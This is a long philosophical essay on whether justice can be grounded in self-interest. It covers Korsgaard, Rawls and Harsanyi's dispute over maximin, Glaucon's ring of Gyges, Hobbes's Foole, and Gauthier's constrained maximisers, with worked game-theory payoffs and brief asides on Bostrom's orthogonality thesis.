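Korsgaard thinks humanity works like citizenship. When a person chooses an end, he claims the standing to decide that it is worth pursuing, and expects others not to interfere and even to help when needed. Kant called the imagined community of beings with this standing the kingdom of ends. Korsgaard compares using force on someone to taking away his vote, and deceiving him to tampering with his ballot.

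The picture also helps answer Sidgwick, who asked why I should adopt aims that come from other people's non-rational desires if what I respect in them is their reason. Korsgaard can reply that voters are entitled to vote for whatever they like, and that I can respect a voter without sharing his taste in candidates.

It is less clear that everyone who pursues an end is claiming a vote. Citizenship gives me a standing that others must recognise because an existing legal order determines who has it, and Korsgaard needs a comparable standing before there are any institutions. Two castaways may race for the same coconut without either claiming a right to it. Ordinary people constantly make such claims because they depend on others to respect them. An agent strong enough to prevent interference could do without making these claims. It might predict what others will do and plan around it, as a sailor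 plans around the tide.

Kant says that every other rational being regards its own existence as an end on the same rational ground as I do. In a footnote, he calls this a postulate for now and says he will support it in the last section of the book. Korsgaard acknowledges that people might raise many concerns about whether her reading of the argument works.

If the argument does work, it covers beings who could never repay a favour or take revenge, and Korsgaard includes animals among them. When people pursue food, comfort and the welfare of their children, they treat their own natural good as worth pursuing. She argues that this commits them to valuing every creature that has a good of its own. No argument from mutual advantage covers so many beings, because animals such as pigs have little to offer in a bargain.

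### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's approach is a form of constitutivism, a family of theories that derive norms from what it is to be an agent. Someone who moves chess pieces without regard for the rules is not playing chess at all. Constitutivists hope to show that, similarly, nobody can act without having certain commitments.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that this would still leave open why anyone should be an agent. He imagines a "shmagent," a being very like an agent but without the aims or commitments that the constitutivist says agency requires. Even if the shmagent is not an agent and its movements are not actions, it can accept the whole theory and still ask why it should want to be an agent or to perform actions. Knowing the rules of chess does not give someone a reason to play. In the same way, Enoch argues, a theory of what agency involves cannot fully explain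 our reasons unless there is also a reason to be an agent.

Some constitutivists reply that agency is inescapable. People can decline a game of chess, but anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already thinking about what to do, as agents do. This may show that nobody can seriously ask Enoch's question from outside agency, but it does not obviously give agency's norms any authority. A person forced to play chess for life might still see no point in winning. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from, and that the objection is weaker than it looks.

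Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, replies more simply that agents can have reasons because of what they are, even if they have no reason to be agents. Nobody had a reason to be born with a body that needs water, yet thirsty people have a reason to drink. This reply seems right, and it removes the demand for a further reason to be an agent. But Korsgaard still has to show that valuing other people's humanity is part of being an agent.

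Her argument may also cover fewer agents than its conclusion suggests. Korsgaard thinks that animals act and in a sense have reasons. An antelope about to be attacked by a lion has a reason to run, although she doesn't know that she has one. But animals have no moral reasons, because they cannot step back and ask whether the grounds of their actions are good ones. A machine that chose brilliant means to a fixed end, but never asked whether the end was worth pursuing, would seem to lack moral reasons too. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, such a machine could be extremely capable. Korsgaard could say that it was not a rational agent in her sense, but that would make little practical difference to the people living near it.

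### Reasons that serve any goal

Mark Schroeder's hypotheticalism doesn't require an agent to reflect on the worth of its ends, because it treats all reasons for action as instrumental. Sharadin explains that treating reasons this way seems to rule out moral reasons, since these are supposed to apply to everyone and people can want anything. Schroeder answers that some acts might promote an agent's goals whatever those goals were. Sharadin illustrates this with a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Every agent with a goal would have a reason to press it, however much their goals differed. If helping a person in need also promoted every agent's goals, every agent would have a reason to help.

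Few acts are much like the button. Returning a lost wallet may earn its owner's goodwill, which serves many goals, but it wouldn't help someone whose only goal was to ruin the owner. Bostrom can ignore such cases because his claim is about almost all goals, not every goal. Schroeder cannot dismiss them so easily if moral reasons are to apply to everyone.

Even where a universal reason exists, it may be too weak to matter. Suppose a driver whose only goal is to win a contract passes an injured stranger on her way to bid for it. Stopping would add 0.1 percentage points to her chance of winning, because there is a tiny chance that the stranger has influence with the client, but the delay would subtract 2 percentage points. She has a reason to stop, but her reason to drive on is twenty times as strong.

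Schroeder can resist this calculation because he denies that a reason's weight depends only on how strongly the agent wants something and how well the act would serve that desire. A reason to save a life could then be weighty even if saving the life barely advanced the agent's goals. But the fact that stopping promotes the driver's goal would no longer explain why she ought to stop. An account of what gives reasons their weight would have to explain that instead.

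A legal penalty could make stopping the better choice for the driver, as the court did for the players in the prisoner's dilemma, but most of her reason to stop would then come from the law.

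## How much of Rawls's argument rests on self-interest?

Rawls asks what rules the hurried driver would choose if she did not know whether she would be the driver or the injured stranger, rather than what would make her stop. Even if she cared only about her own goals, she would probably want a rule that protected the stranger. Her self-interest leads to a just rule only because Rawls limits what she knows, and his reasons for limiting it are moral.

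### The original position

Rawls calls this imaginary choice the original position. The people in it, the parties, choose principles of justice for the main institutions of their society. They are rational in the economist's sense, meaning they take effective means to their ends. They are also mutually disinterested, meaning they take no interest in one another's interests. This does not make them selfish, since a party may care most about a religion or a charitable cause. Each party wants as much as possible for their own aims and, not being envious, does not mind how much the others get.

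The parties choose behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, wealth, race, sex, talents or religion, or even their aims in life. The veil works like the rule that whoever cuts a cake must take the last piece. Even a greedy cutter will cut evenly, because he expects the others to leave him the smallest slice.

Parties who do not know their own aims still need some basis for choosing, and Rawls gives them one with primary goods, which he supposes a rational person wants whatever else they want. These include rights, liberties, opportunities, powers, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect (the features of a society that let people feel their lives are worth something). It is sensible for every party to try to secure a large share, since someone who turns out to have taken a vow of poverty can decline theirs.

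The parties therefore want income and wealth for the same convergent instrumental reasons that Bostrom thinks would lead a capable machine to want resources. The word "powers" makes the two lists look more alike than they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls uses it to mean the prerogatives of an office, such as a judge's authority to pass sentence, not simply the ability to influence other people. Still, someone with enough wealth can often buy influence too. The main difference is that Bostrom's machine may be able to take what it needs, whereas the parties can only agree on rules for sharing, without knowing whom the rules will favour.

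### The two principles

Rawls argues that the parties would agree on two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone can have together. The basic liberties include freedom of conscience, speech and association, the right to vote, and the right to hold personal property. The second principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged (the difference principle). The first principle takes priority, so a society that can secure the basic liberties may not trade them for higher incomes.

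Rawls's informal argument starts from equal shares. No party can reasonably expect more than an equal share, and none has a reason to accept less. Suppose a strictly equal economy would give everyone 30 units of primary goods, while paying some people extra to train as surgeons or run factories would give one group 60 and the other 40. Since the parties are not envious, none would turn down 10 extra units just because others might gain 30. But those who benefit least have, in effect, a veto, so the parties would reject an economy that gave one group 100 and the other 10, because the second group would do worse than under equality.

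### Gambling on a place in society

A party might still be tempted by the 100. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the parties have to choose between these arrangements:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Worst outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement A | 10 | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Arrangement B | 40 | 60 | 40 | 50 |

A party who followed the maximin rule would choose the option whose worst outcome is best, which here is B. They would be choosing as if an enemy were going to assign them their place. A party who expected an equal chance of being in either group and wanted the highest average would choose A.

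The economist Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that rational parties would choose the society with the highest average utility, where utility measures how much people value what they get. They would do so because, in his version, each assumes an equal chance of being any member of society. He had based his own moral theory on a similar choice in the 1950s, before Rawls published the idea. If the numbers in the table were incomes, Harsanyi might well choose B, because extra income usually matters more to the poor. For example, if utility were the square root of income, the average would be about 6.6 in A and 7.0 in B. He and Rawls disagree when the numbers already measure utility.

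Harsanyi thinks maximin is irrational because it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is. He imagines a New Yorker who can keep a dull, badly paid job at home or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The plane might crash, so under maximin he should stay, however small the risk. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. The same problem arises in the table if only one person in a million belongs to group 1. A party who chose A would then be almost certain to get 100 instead of 60, but maximin would still require choosing B.

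Harsanyi objects to the difference principle for similar reasons. In his example, two patients have pneumonia, one of them is also dying of cancer, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. Harsanyi says the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though it would restore the other to full health. Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin was not meant for small-scale decisions, such as a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that a country also has to decide whether to spend its medical resources on those who would benefit most or on the most hopelessly ill. He is right that scale makes no moral difference by itself. But Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their share of primary goods such as income, so a rich man with cancer does not count as one of them. This answers the example, but it also means that the difference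 principle offers little guidance about illness.

Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a bad rule. He thinks it makes sense when three conditions hold: the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Harsanyi attacked the first condition, arguing that anyone who uses maximin in effect treats the worst outcome as nearly certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls later gave this condition only a minor role and relied on the other two.

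Those two make the choice depend on what the numbers stand for. If 40 is a decent life with equal rights and 10 is bondage, B is the sensible choice. If 10 is a modest living with all the same liberties, a party might reasonably take the risk. Rawls concedes something similar in the preface to his revised edition, where he says the case for the difference principle is less evident than the case for the equal liberties.

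Harsanyi could reply that his method also protects people from bondage if bondage is bad enough. If bondage scored −1,000 instead of 10, the average in A would fall to −450. But if only one person in a thousand were in bondage, A would again have the higher average, at about 99 against 60 in B. Harsanyi would say that people accept small risks of disaster whenever they fly. Rawls thinks the original position is different because the parties choose once and for all and must be able to keep the agreement willingly wherever they end up, a consideration he calls the strains of commitment.

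Choosing a society also differs from taking a flight. The New Yorker will probably land safely, and then nobody will have lost anything. But if a million people choose a society in which each has a one-in-a-thousand risk of bondage, a thousand of them will live in bondage.

Rawls and Harsanyi seem to disagree about more than how to handle risk. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the conflict comes from different moral ideals. Rawls's model expresses autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for the sum of everyone's utility. Harsanyi partly confirms this in a footnote, where he says his equal probabilities can be read as the moral principle of giving everyone's interests the same weight. If Moehler is right, self-interest alone does not select a theory of justice, even behind a veil of ignorance, because the theorist also has to decide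 how the parties should treat risk, and that decision is partly moral.

### Where the moral content enters

Rawls imposes the veil because he thinks it is fair. He points out that a man who knew he was rich might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare were unjust, while one who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. Similarly, anyone who knew they were in group 2 would choose arrangement A, and anyone in group 1 would choose B. Rawls thinks that luck in birth or talent should not influence the choice of principles, and he refuses to let people profit from their threat advantage.

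Rawls admits to designing the original position "so that we get the desired solution." If the parties would choose principles that conflict with firm convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, he is prepared to revise either the description of the original position or the convictions until they fit. He calls the result reflective equilibrium. This method would be illegitimate if he were trying to derive justice from self-interest, but he describes his purpose as working out what follows from ideas about fairness that his readers already hold, and for that it is legitimate.

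Rawls also warns against confusing the parties with real citizens. Real people know their own situation and can exploit it. A slave owner might grant that he would have prohibited slavery behind the veil, and then point out that he is not behind it. Ronald Dworkin similarly objected that hypothetical agreements do not bind anyone. Rawls answers that the original position expresses conditions that people do in fact accept, or that philosophical reflection could persuade them to accept. This answer gives a reason to someone who cares about fairness, but it does not change the slave owner's interests.

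Even the parties' agreement depends on more than self-interest. Rawls assumes that they are all capable of a sense of justice, meaning a normally effective desire to do what just principles require, and that they all know this about one another. Each can therefore count on the others to keep the agreement. Without this assumption, they would have to worry about what the strongest would do once they discovered their strength.

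Rawls also gave primary goods a moral basis. In the preface to his revised edition, he admits that the original book left it unclear whether human psychology alone made something a primary good. He decided it did not and redefined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens. A hermit may have no use for a vote, but he needs one to have the same standing as everyone else. The new definition makes the list of primary goods easier to defend as part of a theory of fairness, but the list is no longer simply what almost any agent would want.

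The philosopher Adrian Piper thinks Rawls moved too far from self-interest. In lectures published in 1980, Rawls gave the parties an overriding interest in developing and exercising their sense of justice. Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that they would then choose principles of justice because justice was already what they most wanted. The argument would lose its appeal to cynical and self-seeking people, whom a justification from self-interest ought to reach.

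The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the parties' interest in justice as instrumental. Others avoid anyone who has no sense of justice, so a person needs one to enjoy the benefits of cooperation. This reply restores the connection with self-interest, but it may not show that a person needs an actual sense of justice. A reputation for justice brings many of the same benefits, and a sufficiently clever person might acquire the reputation without the sense of justice.

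### The rational and the reasonable

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls called the theory of justice part of the theory of rational choice. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he withdrew this remark as incorrect and denied that anyone could derive the reasonable from the rational. In his terms, rational people pursue their own ends well, while reasonable people are ready to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep them, provided that others will too.

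Clements and Hauptmann (2002), in *The Reasonable and the Rational Capacities in Political Analysis*, use two emotions to illustrate the difference between these capacities. Someone who tries to get what they want and fails through bad luck is disappointed. If they fail because an opponent rigged the game, they also feel resentment. The disappointment shows that they had a goal, and the resentment shows that they have a sense of how people ought to treat one another.

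Rawls thinks people need to be both reasonable and rational. Agents who were only reasonable would have no ends of their own to pursue through cooperation, while agents who were only rational would lack a sense of justice and would not recognise that other people's claims had independent force. Merely rational agents need not be stupid or inconsistent. As Clements and Hauptmann explain, Kant thought that such an agent could understand the moral law without being moved by it: "to such an agent it is simply a curious idea." Bostrom's machine that cares only about the decimals of pi would fit this description.

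Some rational choice theorists see no need to distinguish reasonable people from rational ones. As Clements and Hauptmann describe this view, a sense of fairness is one more preference, so a reasonable person is just a rational person who happens to want fair terms. An economist can include that preference in the payoffs, like a preference for money or sleep. Clements and Hauptmann reply that people who act fairly are usually applying a principle, not working out which choice would satisfy them most. For example, a shopper who hands back excess change may never consider how much she values honesty.

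Perhaps every principle can be redescribed as a preference, but that would not help derive justice from self-interest. Being rational would help people satisfy a preference for fairness, but it would not give them one. An agent without that preference would not be making a mistake, which is close to what Rawls says about merely rational agents.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable. Clements and Hauptmann note that slave owners and inquisitors also justified their actions by principles, and so exercised the same capacity in a broad sense. Rawls's definition excludes them because it requires reasonable people to want to cooperate as free and equal persons on terms that everyone can accept. But that definition already contains much of his theory of justice. A slave owner who rejects equality can agree that he is unreasonable in Rawls's sense and still ask why that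 should matter to him.

### What would keep a just society stable?

Rawls calls a society of merely rational people a private society. Its members treat institutions purely as means to their own ends, and what each receives depends largely on power and position. The division might happen to be fair, but since nobody wants to act justly, it would normally take sanctions to maintain it. Kant's devils would live in a society of this kind. Rawls denies that private society is the ideal behind his theory.

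In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls discusses a similar arrangement, a truce between opposing interests that he calls a modus vivendi. His example is the religious conflict of the sixteenth century, when both Catholics and Protestants believed that rulers should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other only because neither could win, toleration would end as soon as one side became strong enough.

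Rawls counts rough equality of strength among the normal circumstances of justice, but a modus vivendi depends on that equality lasting. Suppose two groups share 100 units equally under a truce. In a war, each would lose 30 units and the winner would take all 100. If the groups are equally strong, each can expect 20 from fighting (half of 100, minus 30), so both prefer to keep their 50. If one group's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it can expect 60 and has a reason to attack, even though neither group has become more aggressive or less rational.

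Rawls therefore wants just institutions to generate their own support, so that people who grow up under them come to value them and restore them after a crisis. *A Theory of Justice* describes how this could happen in three stages, in each of which people return the concern that others have shown for their good. Children whose parents love them come to love their parents. As they join schools, teams and workplaces, they learn to trust others who visibly do their part. Finally, they see that just institutions benefit them and the people they care about, and they become attached to the principles of justice themselves.

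This process depends on demanding conditions. People must know what principles their institutions follow and see that others generally comply. The least advantaged must also be able to see that the institutions are good for them. In arrangement A, members of group 1 would have to support a system that left them with 10 so that others could have 100. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls thinks expecting people to accept such sacrifices willingly is unrealistic, and he argues that his principles would be more stable than a principle of average utility. He also thinks that acting justly must fit people's own idea of a good life. If it felt like a constant burden, their support would gradually weaken.

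Harsanyi doubts that such a society could last. He says it would be unlike any known to historians, and that whole societies have kept up such public spirit only for short periods, as in revolutions and popular wars. He would rely on the normal mixture of selfish and altruistic motives, and enough respect for justice to stop people violating one another's rights. This position is closer to Rawls's than Harsanyi suggests. Rawls's citizens also have their own plans to pursue, and their sense of justice mainly limits how they pursue them.

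There is still dispute over how strong that limit can be when a group discovers that it could safely take more. Rawls's three stages are a theory of human psychology, which philosophy alone cannot establish. Hetherington (2012), in *The Roles of Moral Psychology in the Philosophy of John Rawls*, concludes that by Rawls's own criteria the theory needs much more psychological and sociological research to support it.

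### Does Rawls belong among the optimists?

Sharadin counts Rawls among the optimists, which is right for one step of Rawls's argument. In the original position, convergent instrumental reasons lead the parties to principles of justice without any benevolence towards one another. Rawls says that mutual disinterest and the veil of ignorance together achieve much the same purpose as benevolence, because each party has to consider the good of anyone they might turn out to be. But this argument is about which principles are fair. It does not predict that people who know their own place in society will adopt or obey them.

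Rawls explains why people would obey by appealing to their sense of justice, which he regards as a normal part of human sociability and does not try to derive from their other goals. He also gives institutions a larger role than they had in the prisoner's dilemma. The court there changed only the players' payoffs, while Rawls expects just institutions to change what people want. If he is right, a just society of human beings could survive shifts in power that would destroy a truce between devils.

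This hope may not extend to every rational agent. Behind the veil of ignorance, Bostrom's machine would have the same reasons as anyone else to choose the two principles, because it would not know that it was powerful or that it cared only about calculating pi. It would lose those reasons once it learned these facts. Fair treatment would not give it new reasons unless it shared the human tendency to return goodwill or found that cooperating helped it calculate more decimals of pi.

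## When is it rational to keep rules one could break?

Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, describes an agent that stops being fair once it learns how strong it is. Socrates claims that justice is worth having both for its own sake and for its results. Plato's brother Glaucon replies that most people class it with exercise and medical treatment, as something unpleasant they put up with for its results. Glaucon doesn't share this view, but he argues for it as forcefully as he can because he wants to hear Socrates refute it.

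### The ring of Gyges

On the view Glaucon describes, the best thing is to wrong others with impunity, and the worst is to suffer wrong without being able to take revenge. People who have experienced both doing and suffering wrong find that suffering it hurts them more than doing it helps them. Those too weak to do wrong and avoid suffering it therefore agree not to wrong each other, and they call the terms of this agreement justice. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma happen to show the same imbalance between harm and gain. If both players are cooperating for 3 points each and one starts exploiting the other, the exploiter gains 2 points and the victim loses 3. Glaucon says that a man strong enough to do wrong safely "would be mad" to agree to refrain.

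Glaucon adds that even the people who keep the agreement do so unwillingly. He tells of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who climbed into a chasm and took a gold ring from a corpse. The shepherd found that turning the ring's setting towards his palm made him invisible. He got himself sent to court as a messenger, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man and an unjust man would behave the same way if each had such a ring.

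The strong man escapes justice because others cannot stop him, even though they can see what he does. The shepherd is an ordinary man whom others could easily punish, and he escapes because they don't know what he has done.

Glaucon then asks Socrates to compare an unjust man whom everyone believes to be just with a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust. The first enjoys high office, a good marriage and profitable partnerships, while the second is tortured on the rack. Socrates eventually answers that injustice disorders the soul, so the unjust man is worse off even if nobody finds him out. This answer would meet the challenge only for people who accept Plato's account of what is good for them. Later writers have mostly sought an answer that would also satisfy someone who cares only about rewards such as political office and profit.

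### Hobbes and the Foole

Hobbes addresses the challenge in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*. A character he calls the Foole says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that they call it unjust to break them. He asks why a reasonable man should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him, especially if he would gain a kingdom and no longer have to fear anyone's power.

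Hobbes thinks promises are not binding when neither side has any security that the other will perform, so he sets these aside. The Foole's question arises when the other side has already performed, or when some power can compel performance. Suppose a man's neighbours guarded his house last night in return for his promise to guard theirs tonight. The question is why he should give up his own sleep tonight when he has already benefited from their guarding.

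Hobbes replies that we should judge an action by what the agent could foresee, so a breach that turns out well by luck was still unreasonable. He then argues that where there is no common power, nobody can protect himself by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs allies. If a man declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies, they will accept or keep him only by mistake, and he cannot count on that. Hobbes argues similarly against seizing a throne. The attempt will probably fail, and if it succeeds, others will learn from it to do the same to the new king.

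But a sensible Foole would not declare anything. Hobbes treats the breach itself as a declaration, but it is one only if somebody notices it. Other people's mistakes are also sometimes predictable, as when a thief can rely on a night watchman falling asleep at two every morning.

The reply also assumes that everyone needs allies, so it does not apply to Glaucon's strong man. Hobbes thought people were roughly equal by nature, and that even if they were not, they would have to treat one another as equals, because people who think themselves equal will not make peace on any other terms. That gives the strong a reason to accept equality only if the others' refusal to make peace would leave them worse off.

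Hobbes relied on coercion as well as prudence. He thought covenants become valid only when some power can compel people to keep them by threatening a punishment "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach."

### How much punishment is enough?

Hobbes's formula leaves out the chance of escaping punishment. As with the devils' fallible judge, obeying is rational only if the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty is at least the 2 points gained by cheating a cooperator. A penalty of 3 exceeds that gain, as Hobbes requires, but it deters only if the court catches at least two offenders in three. A penalty of 10 deters if the court catches at least one in five. The same penalties also deter a player who expects the other to defect, since defecting then gains only 1 point.

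Glaucon's two characters are the limiting cases. The man with the ring has no chance of being caught, so no penalty is large enough to deter him, and the strong man faces no penalty even if he is always caught. Many real offenders fall between these extremes because they have little left to lose. If a bankrupt can lose no more than 4 points, the court has to catch him half the time to deter him, however severe its official sentences are.

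Courts also cost money. Eroğlu (2026), in *On the Possibility of Ex-Ante Constrained Maximization*, recalls Michael Taylor and Elinor Ostrom's argument against Hobbes that the cost of enforcement has to come out of the benefits of cooperation. If running the court takes half a point from each player, they end up with 2.5 points each. That is much better than the 1 point they would get without cooperating, but two people who could trust each other without a court would have 3.

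### Meeting again

People who expect to deal with each other again can do without a court if each can punish the other by refusing to cooperate in future. Suppose both players cooperate until one of them defects, after which both defect for ever. Each gives the present round a weight of 1, the next round *w*, the round after that *w*², and so on. The weight *w* may reflect impatience or the chance that there will be no next round.

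A player who always cooperates gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A player who defects now gets 5, followed by 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*,

which means that *w* must be at least 0.5. Cooperation can therefore survive even if the players toss a coin after every round to decide whether they will ever meet again.

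The threat is believable, because if one player is going to defect for ever, the other does best by defecting too. But it is also harsh, because a single misunderstanding would leave both players 2 points worse off in every later round. They would therefore be tempted to forgive each other and start again, and a player who expects forgiveness has less to fear from defecting.

Cooperation may also break down if the players know which round will be the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both defect in it. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, note that this makes a repeated dilemma with a known end almost the same as a single one, provided the players are rational and all know that they all are. Real players may not reason this way. According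 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds in their experiment, and both cooperated in 60 of them.

Repetition gives the Foole a good reason to guard his neighbours' house, since he will need them again tomorrow, but a weaker reason not to steal a kingdom. If defecting once gained him 50 points instead of 2, the loss of 2 points in each later round would deter him only if he weighted the next round at more than 0.96 of the current one. And once he was king, his neighbours might be unable to impose any loss on him.

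### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted an answer that would work without police and even between people who meet only once. In his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever is best for itself. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by cheating them, and defects against everyone else. (It also insists on reasonably fair terms, which Gauthier defines by a theory of bargaining.)

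MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides the main argument into two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because this brings the highest payoff one can realistically get. Second, once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

The first step depends on people being able to judge each other's dispositions. According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), an early version of Gauthier's theory implied that people were transparent. When Derek Parfit pointed this out, Gauthier assumed instead that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly well but not with certainty.

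It is easier to work out when constraint gives a higher expected payoff if we divide the usual payoffs by 5. Exploiting someone is then worth 1, mutual cooperation 0.6, mutual defection 0.2 and being exploited 0. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakes it for a cooperator and gets exploited. In all other meetings both sides defect and get 0.2. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward ones.

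- **Constrained maximisers** spend half their meetings with their own kind, and a proportion *p* of those meetings bring them an extra 0.4. The other half are with straightforward maximisers, and a proportion *q* of those cost them 0.2. Their average payoff is 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.1*q*.
- **Straightforward maximisers** gain only by exploiting constrained ones. This happens in a proportion *q* of half their meetings and brings them an extra 0.8. Their average payoff is 0.2 + 0.4*q*.

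Constrained maximisers do better if 0.2*p* is greater than 0.5*q*, so they must recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as they are exploited. For example, if *p* is 80 per cent and *q* is 20 per cent, constrained maximisers average 0.34 and straightforward maximisers average 0.28.

Constraint benefits constrained maximisers only if they recognise each other often enough relative to how often they are exploited. The required ratio depends on how common they are. If they make up a tenth of the population, they must recognise each other 6.5 times as often as they are exploited, because they meet few people they can cooperate with and many who would cheat them. If they make up nine tenths, a ratio of about 2.1 is enough. The ratio must always be more than 2, so constraint never benefits people who cannot tell cooperators from cheats at all.

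Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the calculation by allowing for accidents in which one constrained maximiser exploits another, but finds that it still holds only for a single person joining a population that follows fixed rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, the proportion of cooperators depends on their choices, so nobody can take it as given. With *p* at 80 per cent and *q* at 20 per cent, constraint is advantageous only if more than a fifth of the population already practises it. Where nobody does, the first person to try gains nothing and is sometimes cheated. Gauthier's calculation therefore better explains how a cooperative society might last than how one could begin.

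### Faking it

Glaucon's unjust man with a reputation for justice is a straightforward maximiser who has learned to look constrained. The better he pretends, the higher *q* is. Gauthier replies that constrained maximisers have good reason to get better at detecting such people, and that constraint benefits them more as they improve. But cheats have just as good a reason to get better at pretending, and the theory doesn't establish which side will improve faster.

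Uzan-Milofsky raises a different problem that remains even if cooperators can detect every cheat. Gauthier's argument requires them to exclude the cheats they detect, which is often impossible. Suppose a group of runners agree not to take steroids, and one of them suspects that a rival will. He would like to stay clean against the clean runners and dope against the cheat, but they are all in the same race. Similarly, people who build a lighthouse cannot hide its light from ships whose owners refused to pay. If cooperators have to set up a system of exclusion, it may take as many resources as Hobbes's sovereign does.

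Eroğlu tries to extend Gauthier's theory to cases like the lighthouse, where one person has to act first. On this account, it can be rational to build the lighthouse in the hope of repayment, because those who use it then have an obligation to become constrained maximisers. They may well have that obligation, but a shipowner who already has the light is like the man whose neighbours have already stood guard. He can ask, as the Foole does, whether it is rational to meet an obligation when he would gain by breaking it.

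### Moral programs

Detection is less of a problem for computer programs, which can read each other's code. Danielson used this to test Gauthier's idea in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He wrote simple programs that acted on different principles and entered them in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The moral programs did better than the amoral ones.

Two of his principles show what kind of morality succeeded. A conditional cooperator cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only where it has to, with programs that would otherwise defect. The difference matters when they meet a program that cooperates with everyone. The table applies the usual payoffs to a small tournament in which each kind of program plays once against every kind, including its own:

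| | Always cooperates | Conditional | Reciprocal | Always defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Conditional** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| **Reciprocal** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Both of the discriminating programs beat the one that always defects, as Gauthier would hope. But the winner, the reciprocal cooperator, exploits programs that cooperate with everyone. Danielson saw the difficulty and titled one of his chapters "A Moral Monster?" The exploitation is rational, because those programs will cooperate whatever the reciprocal cooperator does. Gauthier's argument has a similar gap. It gives people a reason to keep agreements with partners who could refuse to deal with them, but Glaucon's strong man can take what he wants without partners, so the argument gives him no reason to become a constrained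 maximiser.

### Does a good disposition make every act rational?

Suppose people can detect each other's dispositions, and a constrained maximiser has found a partner who has already cooperated. The maximiser can now get 3 points by keeping the agreement or 5 by breaking it. Being trustworthy has already brought her all the benefit it can in this case. Gauthier says it is still rational for her to keep the agreement, because if a fully rational person's dispositions are rational, so are the choices that express them.

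Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, contrasts Parfit's view with the Inheritance Principle, which holds that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that was rational to acquire. Parfit accepts that becoming someone who keeps agreements may be in a person's self-interest. He denies that this makes it rational to keep an agreement when doing so does the person more harm than good. It could therefore be in a person's self-interest to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. This is not a contradiction, because acquiring a disposition and expressing it are separate acts.

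Parfit's position is easier to accept in cases that have nothing to do with morality. A shopkeeper might become the sort of man who chases every thief, whatever the danger, and find that thieves avoid his shop. One day a stranger who has never heard of him takes some cigarettes and pulls out a knife. The shopkeeper was right to become that sort of man, but it would be odd to conclude that he should now chase this thief.

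Darwall thinks the dispute reflects two ways of building a theory of rationality. Parfit starts with an aim, that one's life should go as well as possible, and judges acts and dispositions separately by how well they serve it. The best disposition may then lead to acts that are not the best, as can happen in ethics. Someone who weighed the consequences of every visit to a friend might be incapable of real friendship, and so do less good overall. The other approach starts with an ideal of the rational person and counts an act as rational if such a person would do it. Darwall compares this to Kant, who derived right action from the good will.

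Gauthier needs to appeal both to the agent's aims, to show that constraint is a good disposition to have, and to the ideal of a rational person, to show that each constrained act is rational. Darwall argues that Gauthier's reasons for starting from self-interest threaten to undermine the second appeal. This seems right. If an agent should adopt the disposition because of its payoffs, it is hard to see why payoffs should stop counting when the time comes to act on it.

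An agent can resolve the conflict between her disposition and her interests by changing what she wants. Duncan MacIntosh's *Preference's Progress* (1991) defends morality as a rational alteration of oneself in this way. If she comes to prefer keeping faith to the extra 2 points, the conflict disappears. But she is then no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and her behaviour rests on something like Rawls's sense of justice. Gauthier also leaned this way in answering Glaucon. Uzan-Milofsky reports him as saying that justice engages a truly just person's feelings, so a man who would misuse the ring was never just.

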